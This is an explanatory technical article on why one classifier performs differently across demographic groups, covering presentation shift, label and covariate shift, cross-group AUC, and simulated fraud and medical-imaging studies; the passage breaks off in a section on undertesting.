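# Why one classifier performs differently across demographic groups: differences in how the outcome shows in the features

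## Classifiers, groups and the ways their data can differ

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, such as scans into diseased or healthy, or bank account applications into fraudulent or honest. To check a classifier for fairness, researchers commonly compare its performance between men and women, or across age or ethnic groups. This practice, called disaggregated evaluation, often reveals gaps. Some come from poor training, and some from labels that are wrong more often in one group. But a gap can appear even when the same rule applies to everybody and every label is correct, because people with the same disease, or the same fraudulent intentions, can look different in the data depending on their group.

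### What a classifier does and how to grade it

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), a paper on medical imaging, gives the example of a model that detects a disease from chest X-rays in patients of both sexes. The features, X, are the contents of the X-ray. The true outcome, Y, is 1 for a patient who has the disease (a positive) and 0 for one who does not (a negative). The demographic group, A, is the patient's sex. The prevalence of the disease in a group is the share of the group that has it, written P(Y = 1 | A), where the bar means "given".

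The model turns X into a score, usually an estimate of the probability of disease, and the classifier marks as positive everyone who scores at or above a threshold. A fixed classifier uses the same scoring rule and threshold for all groups. A group-blind model takes only X as input, while a group-aware model also takes A. The best possible (Bayes-optimal) predictor returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs, which is P(Y = 1 | X) for a group-blind model and P(Y = 1 | X, A) for a group-aware one.

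Accuracy is the share of patients whom the classifier labels correctly. The true positive rate is the share of people with the disease whom it marks positive, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom it marks positive. All three depend on the threshold. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores above a random patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Both patients normally come from the same group, but a cross-group AUC takes the patient with the disease from one group and the patient without it from another.

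A score is calibrated if, among the patients who get a score of 0.7, 70% have the disease, and likewise for every other value. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that calibration is always relative to a particular sample. A score can therefore be calibrated for men but not for women.

Separability is how well the features can distinguish positives from negatives within a group. It is a property of the data, so it does not depend on the classifier.

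### Two ways to split the same data

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and outcome. It splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

In the upper line, we first draw a patient's disease status and then draw an X-ray from patients with that status. P(X | Y) is the class-conditional distribution, which describes how X-rays vary among patients with the disease and among those without it. In the lower line, we first draw an X-ray and then ask how likely the disease is given that X-ray. Both products are always correct, but which is more useful depends on the direction of causation between X and Y.

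*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal from anticausal prediction. Prediction is causal when the features produce the outcome, as when a doctor forecasts a heart attack from blood pressure and smoking, and anticausal when the outcome produces the features. The paper's example of anticausal prediction is recognising handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand, which leaves an image, so a program that recognises the digit infers the cause from its effect. Diagnosis from an X-ray is also anticausal, since the disease produces the shadow on the lung.

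*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) proposes a test for whether predicting a label from a medical image is causal or anticausal. The test is whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. A dermatologist's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", reached by looking at the photograph, would change with it, so predicting the verdict is causal. Some labels are hard to classify. For example, a diagnosis that software extracts from a radiology report may reflect the image, but it may also reflect blood tests that the radiologist had read.

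The direction matters because of an assumption that Schölkopf and colleagues make about nature, namely that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect carry no information about each other. One can change while the other stays put. In an anticausal problem the pieces that move separately are P(Y) and P(X | Y); in a causal problem they are P(X) and P(Y | X). Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, change one piece at a time, each with its own causal graph, and get four simple ways for groups to differ:

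- Label shift. Prevalence differs between the groups, but P(X | Y) is the same. More of the men have the disease, and it looks the same on a man's X-ray as on a woman's.
- Presentation shift. Prevalence is the same, but P(X | Y) differs. Men and women have the disease equally often, but doctors diagnose one sex later, when the damage on the X-ray is worse.
- Covariate shift. P(X) differs, but P(Y | X) is the same. One sex has more of the alarming X-rays, and any given X-ray means the same risk for both.
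- Outcome shift. P(Y | X) differs, so that identical features carry a different risk. In the pure case P(X) is the same in both groups, and something outside the features accounts for the difference in risk.

Real groups can differ in both pieces at once. The general term for what presentation shift isolates is a class-conditional difference, which means that P(X | Y, A) differs between groups, whether or not prevalence also differs. Across groups, people with the same outcome have different features, or the same features in different proportions.

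The word "shift" can mislead because it comes from comparing a model's training data with the data it is later used on, as González and colleagues and most others who write about these categories do. A shift between demographic groups is a difference between two groups at the same time, often within a single dataset. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) use the term this way in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* when they discuss shifts "across patient subgroups". A hospital may deploy a model on exactly the population that supplied its training data and still have a presentation shift between its male and female patients.

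### Mild and severe signs

The four definitions look like four separate boxes, but they overlap. A small example shows how. Reduce the X-ray to one feature, the signs of disease, which are either mild or severe. The disease is present in 20% of people with mild signs and 80% of people with severe signs, and this holds in both of two groups, group A and group B (the two values of the variable A). Half of group A has severe signs, but only a fifth of group B. Out of 100 people in each group:

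| | Severe signs, disease | Severe signs, no disease | Mild signs, disease | Mild signs, no disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

A classifier that marks everyone with severe signs as positive and everyone with mild signs as negative, regardless of group, is correct for 80 people in group A (40 + 40) and 80 in group B (16 + 64), so its accuracy is 80% in both. In each group, 80% of the people it marks positive have the disease. Scores of 0.2 for mild signs and 0.8 for severe signs are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and since P(Y | X) does not depend on the group, a model that also used group membership could not improve on them.

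The true positive rates differ between the groups. The classifier finds 40 of the 50 people with the disease in group A, or 80%, but 16 of the 32 in group B, or 50%. The false positive rate is 20% in group A and about 6% in group B, and the AUC is 0.80 in group A and 0.72 in group B. No other way of using this one feature would raise group B's AUC above 0.72, so separability itself is lower in group B.

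This is covariate shift, since the groups differ in P(X) but have the same P(Y | X). It is also a class-conditional difference, because among people who have the disease, 80% of group A show severe signs, compared with 50% of group B. Prevalence differs too, at 50% in group A and 32% in group B.

Nothing about these particular numbers is special. González and colleagues note that P(X) is just the class-conditional distributions averaged according to prevalence:

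P(X) = P(Y = 1) P(X | Y = 1) + P(Y = 0) P(X | Y = 0)

If P(X) differs between groups, then prevalence or P(X | Y) must differ too. Prevalence alone can produce covariate shift only when positives and negatives never share a feature value, so that the features fully determine the outcome. A change in prevalence then alters P(X) but leaves P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) unchanged, which makes the case both label shift and covariate shift. (One definition excludes this case by requiring covariate shift to change P(X | Y).) Medical features rarely determine the outcome fully. If any feature value that occurs in both groups leaves the outcome uncertain, covariate shift also involves a difference in P(X | Y).

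### How the two conditionals hang together

Bayes' rule is the reason, and it is easiest to read in terms of odds:

P(Y = 1 | X) / P(Y = 0 | X) = [P(X | Y = 1) / P(X | Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)]

The left side is the odds of disease for someone with features X. The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common those features are among people with the disease than among people without it. The last bracket is the odds of disease before anyone looks at the features, and these odds depend only on prevalence.

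In group A, severe signs have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The prior odds are even, so the odds of disease given severe signs are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. In group B, the likelihood ratio is 8.5, because hardly anyone in that group without the disease has severe signs. The prior odds are 32 to 68, so the odds given severe signs are 8.5 × 32/68 = 4, the same as in group A. Severe signs are much stronger evidence of disease in group B, but the lower prevalence exactly offsets this.

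If half of group B has the disease, as in group A, and group B's class-conditional distributions are unchanged, the offset disappears and P(Y | X) differs between the groups. This is now a presentation shift. Severe signs in group B mean an 89% risk instead of 80%, and mild signs mean 35% instead of 20%. The classifier still finds only half of group B's positives, and its accuracy there drops to 72%.

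A presentation shift usually changes P(Y | X) too, although the effects can cancel. Suppose signs are mild, moderate or severe, with risks of 20%, 50% and 80% respectively in both groups. In group A, 40% of people have mild signs, 20% moderate and 40% severe. In group B, the split is 10%, 80% and 10%. Prevalence is 50% in both groups, but 64% of group A's positives have severe signs, compared with 16% of group B's. The groups therefore meet the definitions of both covariate shift and presentation shift.

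### One difference, many names

Researchers have not settled on a name for a difference in P(X | Y). Pfohl and colleagues call it "presentation shift". In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) use a closely related term, "presentation disparity", when members of different groups show different disease features for the same underlying condition. The cause can be biological, as when breast cancer appears differently in men and women because breast density differs. It can also be administrative, as when clinics in some places refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics elsewhere, so the disease is further along by the time of the scan. Jones and Glocker (2025) keep the term "presentation disparity" in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*.

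Castro and colleagues' "manifestation shift" is narrower in one respect, because it covers only changes in how the disease affects the body. In their model, the disease, Y, alters the patient's actual anatomy, Z, which the scanner records as the image, X. Manifestation shift is a change in P(Z | Y), while a change in P(X | Z), such as a different scanner or protocol, is "acquisition shift". Either one changes P(X | Y), so groups whose disease is physically identical can still show a class-conditional difference if one group attends hospitals with older machines.

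Research on bank fraud has produced two names for a difference between groups in how the outcome shows in the features. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) calls it a "group-wise distinct class-conditional distribution", which is clumsy but exact. In the paper's example, fraudsters like to impersonate older people, who have larger credit lines, and use fake e-mail addresses to do it. A suspicious address is then better evidence of fraud when the stated age is high, even if fraud is equally common at all ages. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) uses the name "separability disparity" and gives the example of a poorly lit cash machine that signals card cloning only for the age group that uses such machines. However, its formula requires only that the joint distribution of X and Y differ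 between groups, so it also covers label shift alone. *Understanding Unfairness* gives the same formula for its broadest category of bias.

"Conditional shift" is the easiest term to misread, because it has two opposite meanings. In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) it means that P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) stays fixed, and *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses it the same way. In *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) it means a change in P(Y | X), as does "conditional distribution shift" in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025). "Conditional outcome shift" in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) is likewise a change in the distribution of Y. "Conditional difference" on its own could have either meaning, which matters in the example of the mild and severe signs, where P(X |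 Y) differs between the groups but P(Y | X) does not.

| Name | Used by | What differs | Relation to a class-conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation shift | Pfohl and colleagues | Features given the outcome, at equal prevalence | The pure case |
| Presentation disparity | Jones and colleagues; Jones and Glocker | Disease features for the same condition | Nearly the same, but defined by its cause |
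| Manifestation shift | Castro and colleagues | Anatomy given the outcome, between training and test data | Narrower: leaves out scanners and protocols |
| Group-wise distinct class-conditional distribution | Pombal and colleagues | Features given the outcome, at any prevalence | The same |
| Separability disparity | Jesus and colleagues | Features and outcome jointly | Broader: the formula admits label shift |
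| Conditional shift | *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*; *TAFFY* | Features given the outcome, at equal prevalence, between datasets | The pure case, for datasets instead of groups |
| Conditional shift | *Beyond Reweighting* | Outcome given the features | A different thing: outcome shift |

"Separability" is also used in two senses. Jones and Glocker's "subgroup separability" is how easily a model can tell from an image which group the patient belongs to, which is not directly related to how easily it can tell sick patients from healthy ones. Subgroup separability varies a great deal. Their classifiers recognised a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.986 from the chest X-rays in one large dataset, but only 0.642 from photographs of the back of the eye.

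## How a fixed classifier comes to perform differently in two groups

A class-conditional difference can affect a fixed classifier's performance because the classifier gives different scores to different features. Deriving this effect takes only a few steps and also shows which performance measures depend on prevalence.

### From features to error rates

Write the score as S = f(X), where f is the same function for everyone. In group a, the share of people with outcome y who score at least t is

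P(S ≥ t | Y = y, A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ t | Y = y, A = a)

The right side is the probability that such a person's features fall in the region where f is at least t. That region is the same for both groups, so the probability can differ between them only if the class-conditional distribution, P(X | Y = y, A = a), differs. Setting y = 1 gives the group's true positive rate at threshold t, and setting y = 0 gives its false positive rate.

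Two outcomes and two groups make four score distributions. The AUC within a group compares the scores of that group's positives with those of its negatives, so it too depends only on P(X | Y, A). Prevalence matters only once we get to accuracy:

accuracy = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

This is why accuracy was equal across the two groups in the earlier example of mild and severe signs, even though the classifier missed a far larger share of group B's positives. Group B had fewer positives to miss, and the classifier rarely produced false positives there.

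A class-conditional difference does not always affect performance. A score usually discards most of the information in X, and differences in the discarded part do not affect the score. For example, if the hospitals that serve one group print a larger date in the corner of each X-ray but f ignores the corner, the scores stay the same. Even when the score distributions differ, they may put the same share of people above a particular threshold.

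### When only prevalence differs

Under label shift, P(X | Y) is the same in both groups, so the four score distributions reduce to two, one for positives and one for negatives. The output of a fixed function depends on the outcome only through the features, so people with the same outcome have the same distribution of outputs in both groups. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove this for training and test data in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, and the same proof applies to groups. The true positive rate, the false positive rate and the AUC are therefore equal across groups.

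Pfohl and colleagues note that this holds for any group-blind model, whether optimal or arbitrary, and that label shift is the only one of their settings that guarantees it. The guarantee doesn't extend to group-aware models, because they can apply a different function to each group. If the disease is rarer among women, for example, a model that uses the patient's sex will give a woman a lower score than a man with the same X-ray. At a shared threshold, it then marks fewer women positive, both among those who have the disease and among those who don't.

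Under label shift, even a group-blind model can be more accurate in one group than in another. Take a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Its accuracy is 85% in a group where half the people have the disease, but 81% where a tenth do, because it is better at recognising positives than negatives and the second group has more negatives. Accuracy would stay the same only if the classifier were equally good at both. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) warns that comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalence is generally not meaningful. Part of the paper's solution is to reweight the positives and negatives in one sample until its prevalence matches the other's.

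Prevalence is less likely to differ on its own than it may seem. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, discuss a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and the diary is free. Here the features cause the outcome. Suppose the diary is free on half of all days, whatever the weather, and a classifier predicts golf whenever the weather is pleasant. If half of all days are pleasant, the golfer plays on 25% of days, and the classifier's false positive rate is 33%. If 80% of days are pleasant, the golfer plays on 40% of days, and the false positive rate is 67%. The better weather that leads to more golf also makes a larger share of the days without golf pleasant, and the classifier wrongly predicts golf on those pleasant days.

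When the outcome causes the features, as in diagnosis, prevalence can change while P(X | Y), the distribution of features given the outcome, stays the same. During an epidemic more people have the infection, but each infected person's symptoms are much the same as before. Fawcett and Flach add an exception for outcomes that have subtypes. Their example is mobile phone fraud, where both fraudsters and legitimate users include several kinds of people who behave differently. If the mix of subtypes changes, P(X | Y) changes too, even if each subtype behaves as before.

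The same thing can happen between demographic groups. Suppose a disease has two subtypes, and a classifier catches 95% of cases of the first and 60% of the second. Its true positive rate is 88% in a group where the first subtype makes up 80% of cases, and 67% in a group where it makes up 20%. Each subtype looks the same in both groups, but the groups have a class-conditional difference because their mix of subtypes differs.

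### Two groups of exam scores

Normal distributions make it possible to calculate all of these measures exactly. If positives and negatives have normally distributed scores, the difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

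AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the positives' scores, μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the negatives' scores, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* simplifies the formula to Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation.

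*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with exam scores in two groups. In group 1, negatives follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and positives follow N(4, 1). In group 0, positives also follow N(4, 1), but negatives follow N(1, 1). Half of each group is positive, so the groups differ only in how the outcome shows in the scores, which makes this a pure presentation shift. The classifier accepts everyone in either group who scores 2 or more, the most accurate threshold for group 1.

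| | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Group 0 | 2 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 90.9% | 0.983 |
| Group 0 | 2.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.983 |

The positives have the same distribution in both groups, so the true positive rates are equal at the shared threshold and the whole gap in accuracy comes from the negatives. A negative in group 1 is wrongly accepted only if it scores at least two standard deviations above its group's mean for negatives, while a negative in group 0 has to score only one above. The AUC is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998 in group 1 and Φ(3/√2) = 0.983 in group 0.

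The same exam score also carries a different meaning in each group. By Bayes' rule, someone who scores exactly 2 has a 50% chance of being a positive in group 1, but only an 18% chance in group 0. The shared threshold is therefore too lenient for group 0, whose own best threshold is 2.5, halfway between its two means. (Dutta and colleagues print 1.5, but their own formula gives 2.5.)

Moving group 0's threshold to 2.5 raises its accuracy from 90.9% to 93.3%, which narrows the accuracy gap from 6.8 points to 4.4. The true positive rates, which were equal, now differ because the stricter threshold rejects more of group 0's positives. Neither training errors nor wrong labels cause these gaps, since the distributions are known exactly. No other threshold on the exam score would raise group 0's accuracy above 93.3%.

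### Ranking people from both groups together

Many scores are used to rank people rather than sort them into two classes. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes clinicians who can treat only a limited number of patients and therefore choose those ranked highest. Patients from different groups then compete for the same places, but the AUC within each group does not measure how well the score ranks patients from one group against patients from the other.

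Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, to fill this gap:

xAUC(a, b) = P(a random positive from group a scores above a random negative from group b)

Two groups, A and B, have two cross-group AUCs. One compares A's positives with B's negatives, and the other compares B's positives with A's negatives. The AUC for the whole population is a weighted average of these two and the two within-group AUCs. Each AUC's weight is the share of all positives who belong to the group its positives come from, times the share of all negatives who belong to the group its negatives come from.

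In the exam example, xAUC(1, 0) compares positives from N(4, 1) with negatives from N(1, 1), which gives Φ(3/√2) = 0.983. xAUC(0, 1) compares positives from N(4, 1) with negatives from N(0, 1), which gives Φ(4/√2) = 0.998. A positive from group 1 therefore ranks below a negative from group 0 in 1.7% of pairs, while a positive from group 0 ranks below a negative from group 1 in 0.2%. Group 1's positives are at a disadvantage in the shared ranking, even though group 1 has the higher AUC, because group 0's negatives score higher than group 1's. Those higher scores help group 0's negatives if high scorers are admitted to university, but would harm them if high scorers were treated as suspects.

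A classifier can have the same AUC within each of two groups and still rank people who have the outcome in one group above people who don't in the other more often than the reverse. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on data from the Framingham Heart Study to predict coronary heart disease over ten years. The AUC was 0.768 among men and among women. But men who developed the disease ranked above women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it ranked above men who did not in only 73.7%. If preventive care went to the people ranked highest, women who needed it would lose places to men who didn't need it more often than the reverse.

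Kallus and Zhou's best-known case uses data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether people will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, alleged racial bias because the tool's true and false positive rates differed between Black and white people. The tool's maker replied that its AUC was similar in both groups. Kallus and Zhou trained their own score on the COMPAS data to rank people who did not reoffend above people who reoffended violently. Its AUC was slightly higher among Black people (0.737) than among white people (0.701). Yet Black people who did not reoffend ranked above white violent reoffenders in only 60% of pairs, while white people who did not reoffend ranked above Black violent reoffenders in 81%.

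Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) give an extreme example in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, where the score is four times the group's number plus the true outcome (0 or 1). Negatives get 4 and positives get 5 in group 1, while negatives get 8 and positives get 9 in group 2. The AUC is 1 within each group. It is 0 when group 1's positives are compared with group 2's negatives, because every one of those positives scores lower, and 1 when group 2's positives are compared with group 1's negatives. If the groups are the same size and half of each is positive, the overall AUC is 0.75.

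The paper also finds the problem in real data, where the groups are tasks rather than demographic groups. It compares 35 methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers on four tasks, each a set of questions. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUC on all four tasks but the lower AUC on some mixture of them. Adjusting each method so that its scores had about the same distribution on every task eliminated all 66 reversals.

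For a group-blind score, pure label shift would make both cross-group AUCs equal to the within-group ones, because positives would have the same score distribution in both groups, and so would negatives. A cross-group gap too large to be sampling error therefore means that P(X | Y, A) differs between the groups. This does not settle whether the gap is unfair. Kallus and Zhou point out that the measure compares random people with given outcomes, regardless of how common those outcomes are in each group. Treating a gap as a problem when prevalence differs assumes that this is the right comparison.

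### Moved, closer or turned

Different kinds of class-conditional difference between groups require different repairs. Three simple forms help in thinking about real cases, which often mix them.

In the first case, the scores of one group's positives and negatives shift by the same amount. Suppose a second group of exam takers has negatives at N(1, 1) and positives at N(5, 1), one point higher than group 1, as could happen with an easier version of the exam. The differences between positives and negatives within the group stay the same, so the AUC is still 0.998. At the threshold of 2, however, the false positive rate is 15.9%, and accuracy is 92.0%, compared with 97.7% in group 1. Raising the second group's threshold to 3 restores its accuracy to 97.7%, but this uses group membership in the decision, which may be controversial or unlawful.

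The AUC does not show this kind of difference because it is not calculated at a single threshold. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that the AUC is one half plus an average, over all thresholds, of the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, with most weight on thresholds where many scores lie. The AUC of the higher-scoring group therefore gives more weight to higher thresholds, while an institution with a single policy applies the same threshold to everyone. At a threshold of 2, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 95 points in group 1 and 84 points in the group that moved.

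The move does show in the cross-group AUCs. Positives in the higher-scoring group score above group 1's negatives in 99.98% of pairs, while group 1's positives score above the higher-scoring group's negatives in 98.3%. More generally, any change to one group's scores that preserves their order leaves the AUC within that group unchanged but can alter both cross-group AUCs. Kallus and Zhou used such a change to bring the two cross-group AUCs for COMPAS to 0.724 and 0.716, and the overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730.

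In the second form, positives and negatives are closer together, so separability falls. Group 0 in the exam example has both a shifted midpoint between its two means (2.5 instead of 2) and a shorter distance between them (3 instead of 4). A new threshold recovers the 2.4 points of accuracy lost to the shifted midpoint. The remaining 4.4 points are lost because the means are closer together. When two equally common classes have normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 and means d apart, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d/2), which is 97.7% for d = 4 and 93.3% for d = 3.

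Noisier measurement has the same effect. If the means stay at 0 and 4 but both standard deviations rise from 1 to 4/3, the distance is again only three standard deviations. Late diagnosis can also create a difference between groups. If doctors diagnose the disease later in men, when the damage is worse, the X-rays of sick men will be easier to tell from those of healthy men, and the AUC will tend to be lower for women. No threshold or model can undo the loss without better measurements or new features. Dutta and colleagues measure separability with Chernoff information, an approximation to the best achievable accuracy, and they see the lower separability itself as the source of unfairness.

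The third form needs at least two features. The positives and negatives are equally far apart in both groups, but in different directions. Chang and colleagues give the example of heart disease, where the most informative symptoms may differ between women and men. Two symptoms can be drawn as the axes of a graph, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction within each class. In one group, the disease raises the first symptom by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. A score built for that group uses only the first symptom, and its AUC there is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92.

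In the other group, the disease also moves people a distance of 2, but at an angle of 60° to the first group's direction. It raises the first symptom by 1 and the second by about 1.73. The score picks up only the first part. In general, if the distance is d and the angle is φ, the score sees a separation of d cos φ, and its AUC is

AUC = Φ(d cos φ / √2)

With d = 2 and φ = 60°, the AUC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. Small angles lower it only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.91 at 20°. At 90° the score is no better than chance, and beyond that it ranks sick people below healthy people more than half the time.

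No threshold on the old score can correct for a change in direction between groups, because the score leaves out the symptom that matters most in the second group. A model built for the second group can correct for it by using that group's own direction, which gives an AUC of 0.92 there. A single linear score that points halfway between the two directions gives an AUC of 0.89 in both groups, which closes the gap but is worse for each group than its own model.

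A turn and a loss of separability can produce the same scores, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which has occurred. In the 60° example, the second group's positives and negatives score one standard deviation apart on average. The scores would be the same if the disease raised the first symptom by 1 and did nothing else, in which case no model could achieve an AUC above 0.76. Researchers have to train a model on the second group's data, using the original features, to find out which is true. If the AUC rises well above 0.76 on new patients from that group, the features were informative and the original score combined them wrongly for that group. If it does not rise, the features may be less informative for that group, or there may have been too little training data.

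## Simulating the difference and what the simulations found

Researchers can measure a performance gap between groups of real patients or bank customers, but they rarely know for certain what caused it. In a simulation, they set the cause themselves by choosing how the outcome shows in each group's features. They keep everything else as equal as they can, train ordinary models on the simulated data and measure the gap. Pfohl and colleagues do this to compare the four kinds of shift. Other researchers have done it with bank fraud, clinical risk scores and medical images.

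### Bank applications with two invented features

Pombal and colleagues used more than 500,000 real applications to open an account at a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They assigned each application to an invented group, A or B, and added two invented features. They drew the features' values from four two-dimensional normal distributions, one for each combination of group and outcome. The distributions for fraudulent and honest applications were well separated in group B but overlapped in group A, so the two features helped little in detecting fraud in group A. The groups were the same size and had the same fraud rate. Because the groups were invented, the bank's own features should be about as informative in one as in the other, which confines the presentation shift to the two added features.

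The team trained models on the first six months of applications and tested them on the last two. They used six common algorithms with 50 settings each, and repeated this on ten fresh random draws of the invented columns. The threshold allowed each model to flag 5% of all honest applicants, a limit based on business needs.

The models flagged a larger share of honest applicants in group A than in group B, and also missed a larger share of fraudsters. In a separate experiment without the two added features, Pombal and colleagues set group A's fraud rate at two or four times group B's. The models again flagged a larger share of honest applicants in group A, but missed a smaller share of its fraudsters.

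An identity that the paper takes from Alexandra Chouldechova helps to explain the contrast. Precision is the share of flagged applications that really are fraudulent. Within any group,

false positive rate = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

If precision is equal across groups, the group with more fraud must have a higher false positive rate for any given true positive rate. If prevalence is equal instead, a group with more false positives and fewer true positives must have lower precision, as happened in group A.

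The identity fixes only the ratio of the two rates, so a class-conditional difference need not raise both kinds of error. In the earlier example of mild and severe signs, group B had more missed cases than group A but fewer false positives, even at equal prevalence. The finding that group A did worse on both kinds of error is about these particular features, models and threshold.

Hiding the group from the model also had different effects in the two experiments. When only the fraud rate differed, it was enough to balance the error rates, as the theory of label shift predicts for a group-blind model. When the difference was in the two added features, there was no prevalence gap to correct, and hiding the group made the disparity in false positives worse.

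A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose 1% of applications in each of two equal-sized groups are fraudulent, and the model checks for a suspicious pattern. In group B, 80% of fraudsters and 1% of honest applicants show the pattern. In group A, 9% of both fraudsters and honest applicants show it, so it doesn't help distinguish them. A group-aware model can rely on the pattern in group B and ignore it in group A. Across both groups, 8% of applications with the pattern are fraudulent, against 0.6% of those without it, so a group-blind model treats the pattern as a warning sign for everyone. If it flags every application with the pattern, it flags 9% of honest applicants in group A and 1% in group B, or 5% overall.

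The results also depended on the algorithm. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, had been the most robust for fairness in the other experiments. With the two added features, random forests became the most unfair algorithm, and their results varied most from one random draw to the next.

Wrong labels can produce a similar pattern. In another experiment, Pombal and colleagues relabelled some of group A's honest training applications as fraudulent, until the group appeared to have twice group B's fraud rate. Precision was again lower in group A. Low precision in one group could therefore mean either that its fraud is harder to detect or that its labels are worse.

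Unequal group size, by contrast, caused no unfairness on average. Pombal and colleagues assigned applications to groups at random, with 50%, 90% or 99% in group A, so that the groups differed only in size. When the sizes were very unequal, individual models could still be quite unfair to either group, and chance is a likely reason. With 500,000 applications spread evenly over eight months, a group with 1% of them would have about 1,250 in the two test months, of which only a dozen or so would be fraudulent. Missing one more fraudulent application would raise the group's false negative rate by about eight percentage points.

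Because the researchers created the difference between the groups themselves, they know what caused the gap in performance. But they also chose how far apart to place the four distributions, so the size of the gap doesn't indicate how large gaps between real groups are. They tested only one degree of difference, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the gap grows as one group becomes less separable.

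### A public version with real ages

The bank could not publish its customers' applications, so Jesus and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, trained a generative model on a version of the data with added noise. They used it to create the Bank Account Fraud datasets, six public datasets with a million artificial applications each. The datasets divide applicants into those aged 50 and under and those over 50. In the base dataset, the older group makes up 23% of applicants and has a fraud rate of 1.8%, twice the younger group's 0.9%.

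Two of the variants build in a difference in separability. In Variant III, the groups are equal in size and each has a fraud rate of 1.1%, but two added features make fraud easier to detect in the younger group. In Variant V, fraud is easier to detect in the younger group for the first six months but not in the last two. This simulates fraudsters learning to evade detection, so that a signal a model relied on in training stops working.

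Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of LightGBM, a popular algorithm for tabular data, on each dataset. They recorded the true positive rate at an overall false positive rate of 5%, and divided the lower of the two groups' false positive rates by the higher, so that a ratio of 1 means equality. On the base dataset, the ratio for the best-performing models was around 0.3, so honest older applicants were more than three times as likely to be flagged as honest younger ones. On Variant III, the added features helped the models catch more fraud than on the base dataset, but the ratio was no better, even though the groups were now equal in size and in prevalence of fraud. On Variant V, the models caught much less fraud than on Variant III and were no fairer.

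The design does not show whether the two added features caused the remaining unfairness in Variant III. Age is a real attribute in the data, and the generative model reproduced whatever relations it had with the other features, so Variant III contains the original differences between age groups as well as the new one. Variant I offers a partial check, because its groups have equal fraud rates and no added features, and many models were fairer on it than on the base dataset. But older applicants make up only 10% of Variant I, so it differs from Variant III in group sizes as well as in the added features.

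Unlike Pombal and colleagues, this team did not repeat the experiment with new random draws. The artificial data are also harder to learn from. The best model caught 75% of fraud in the real applications, but 56% when the team trained and tested on the artificial ones.

### Rotated boundaries and untested patients

Both fraud studies measure gaps when one group's features are less informative. Chang and colleagues instead simulated a disease that the features reveal perfectly in both groups, but in different ways. They combined this with a common flaw in medical records. Researchers often take a patient's outcome from a laboratory test and count anyone who never had the test as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, more of its sick patients are labeled healthy. They call a difference in testing rates "disparate censorship", and use "undertesting" when doctors test one group less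 than another at the same level of risk.

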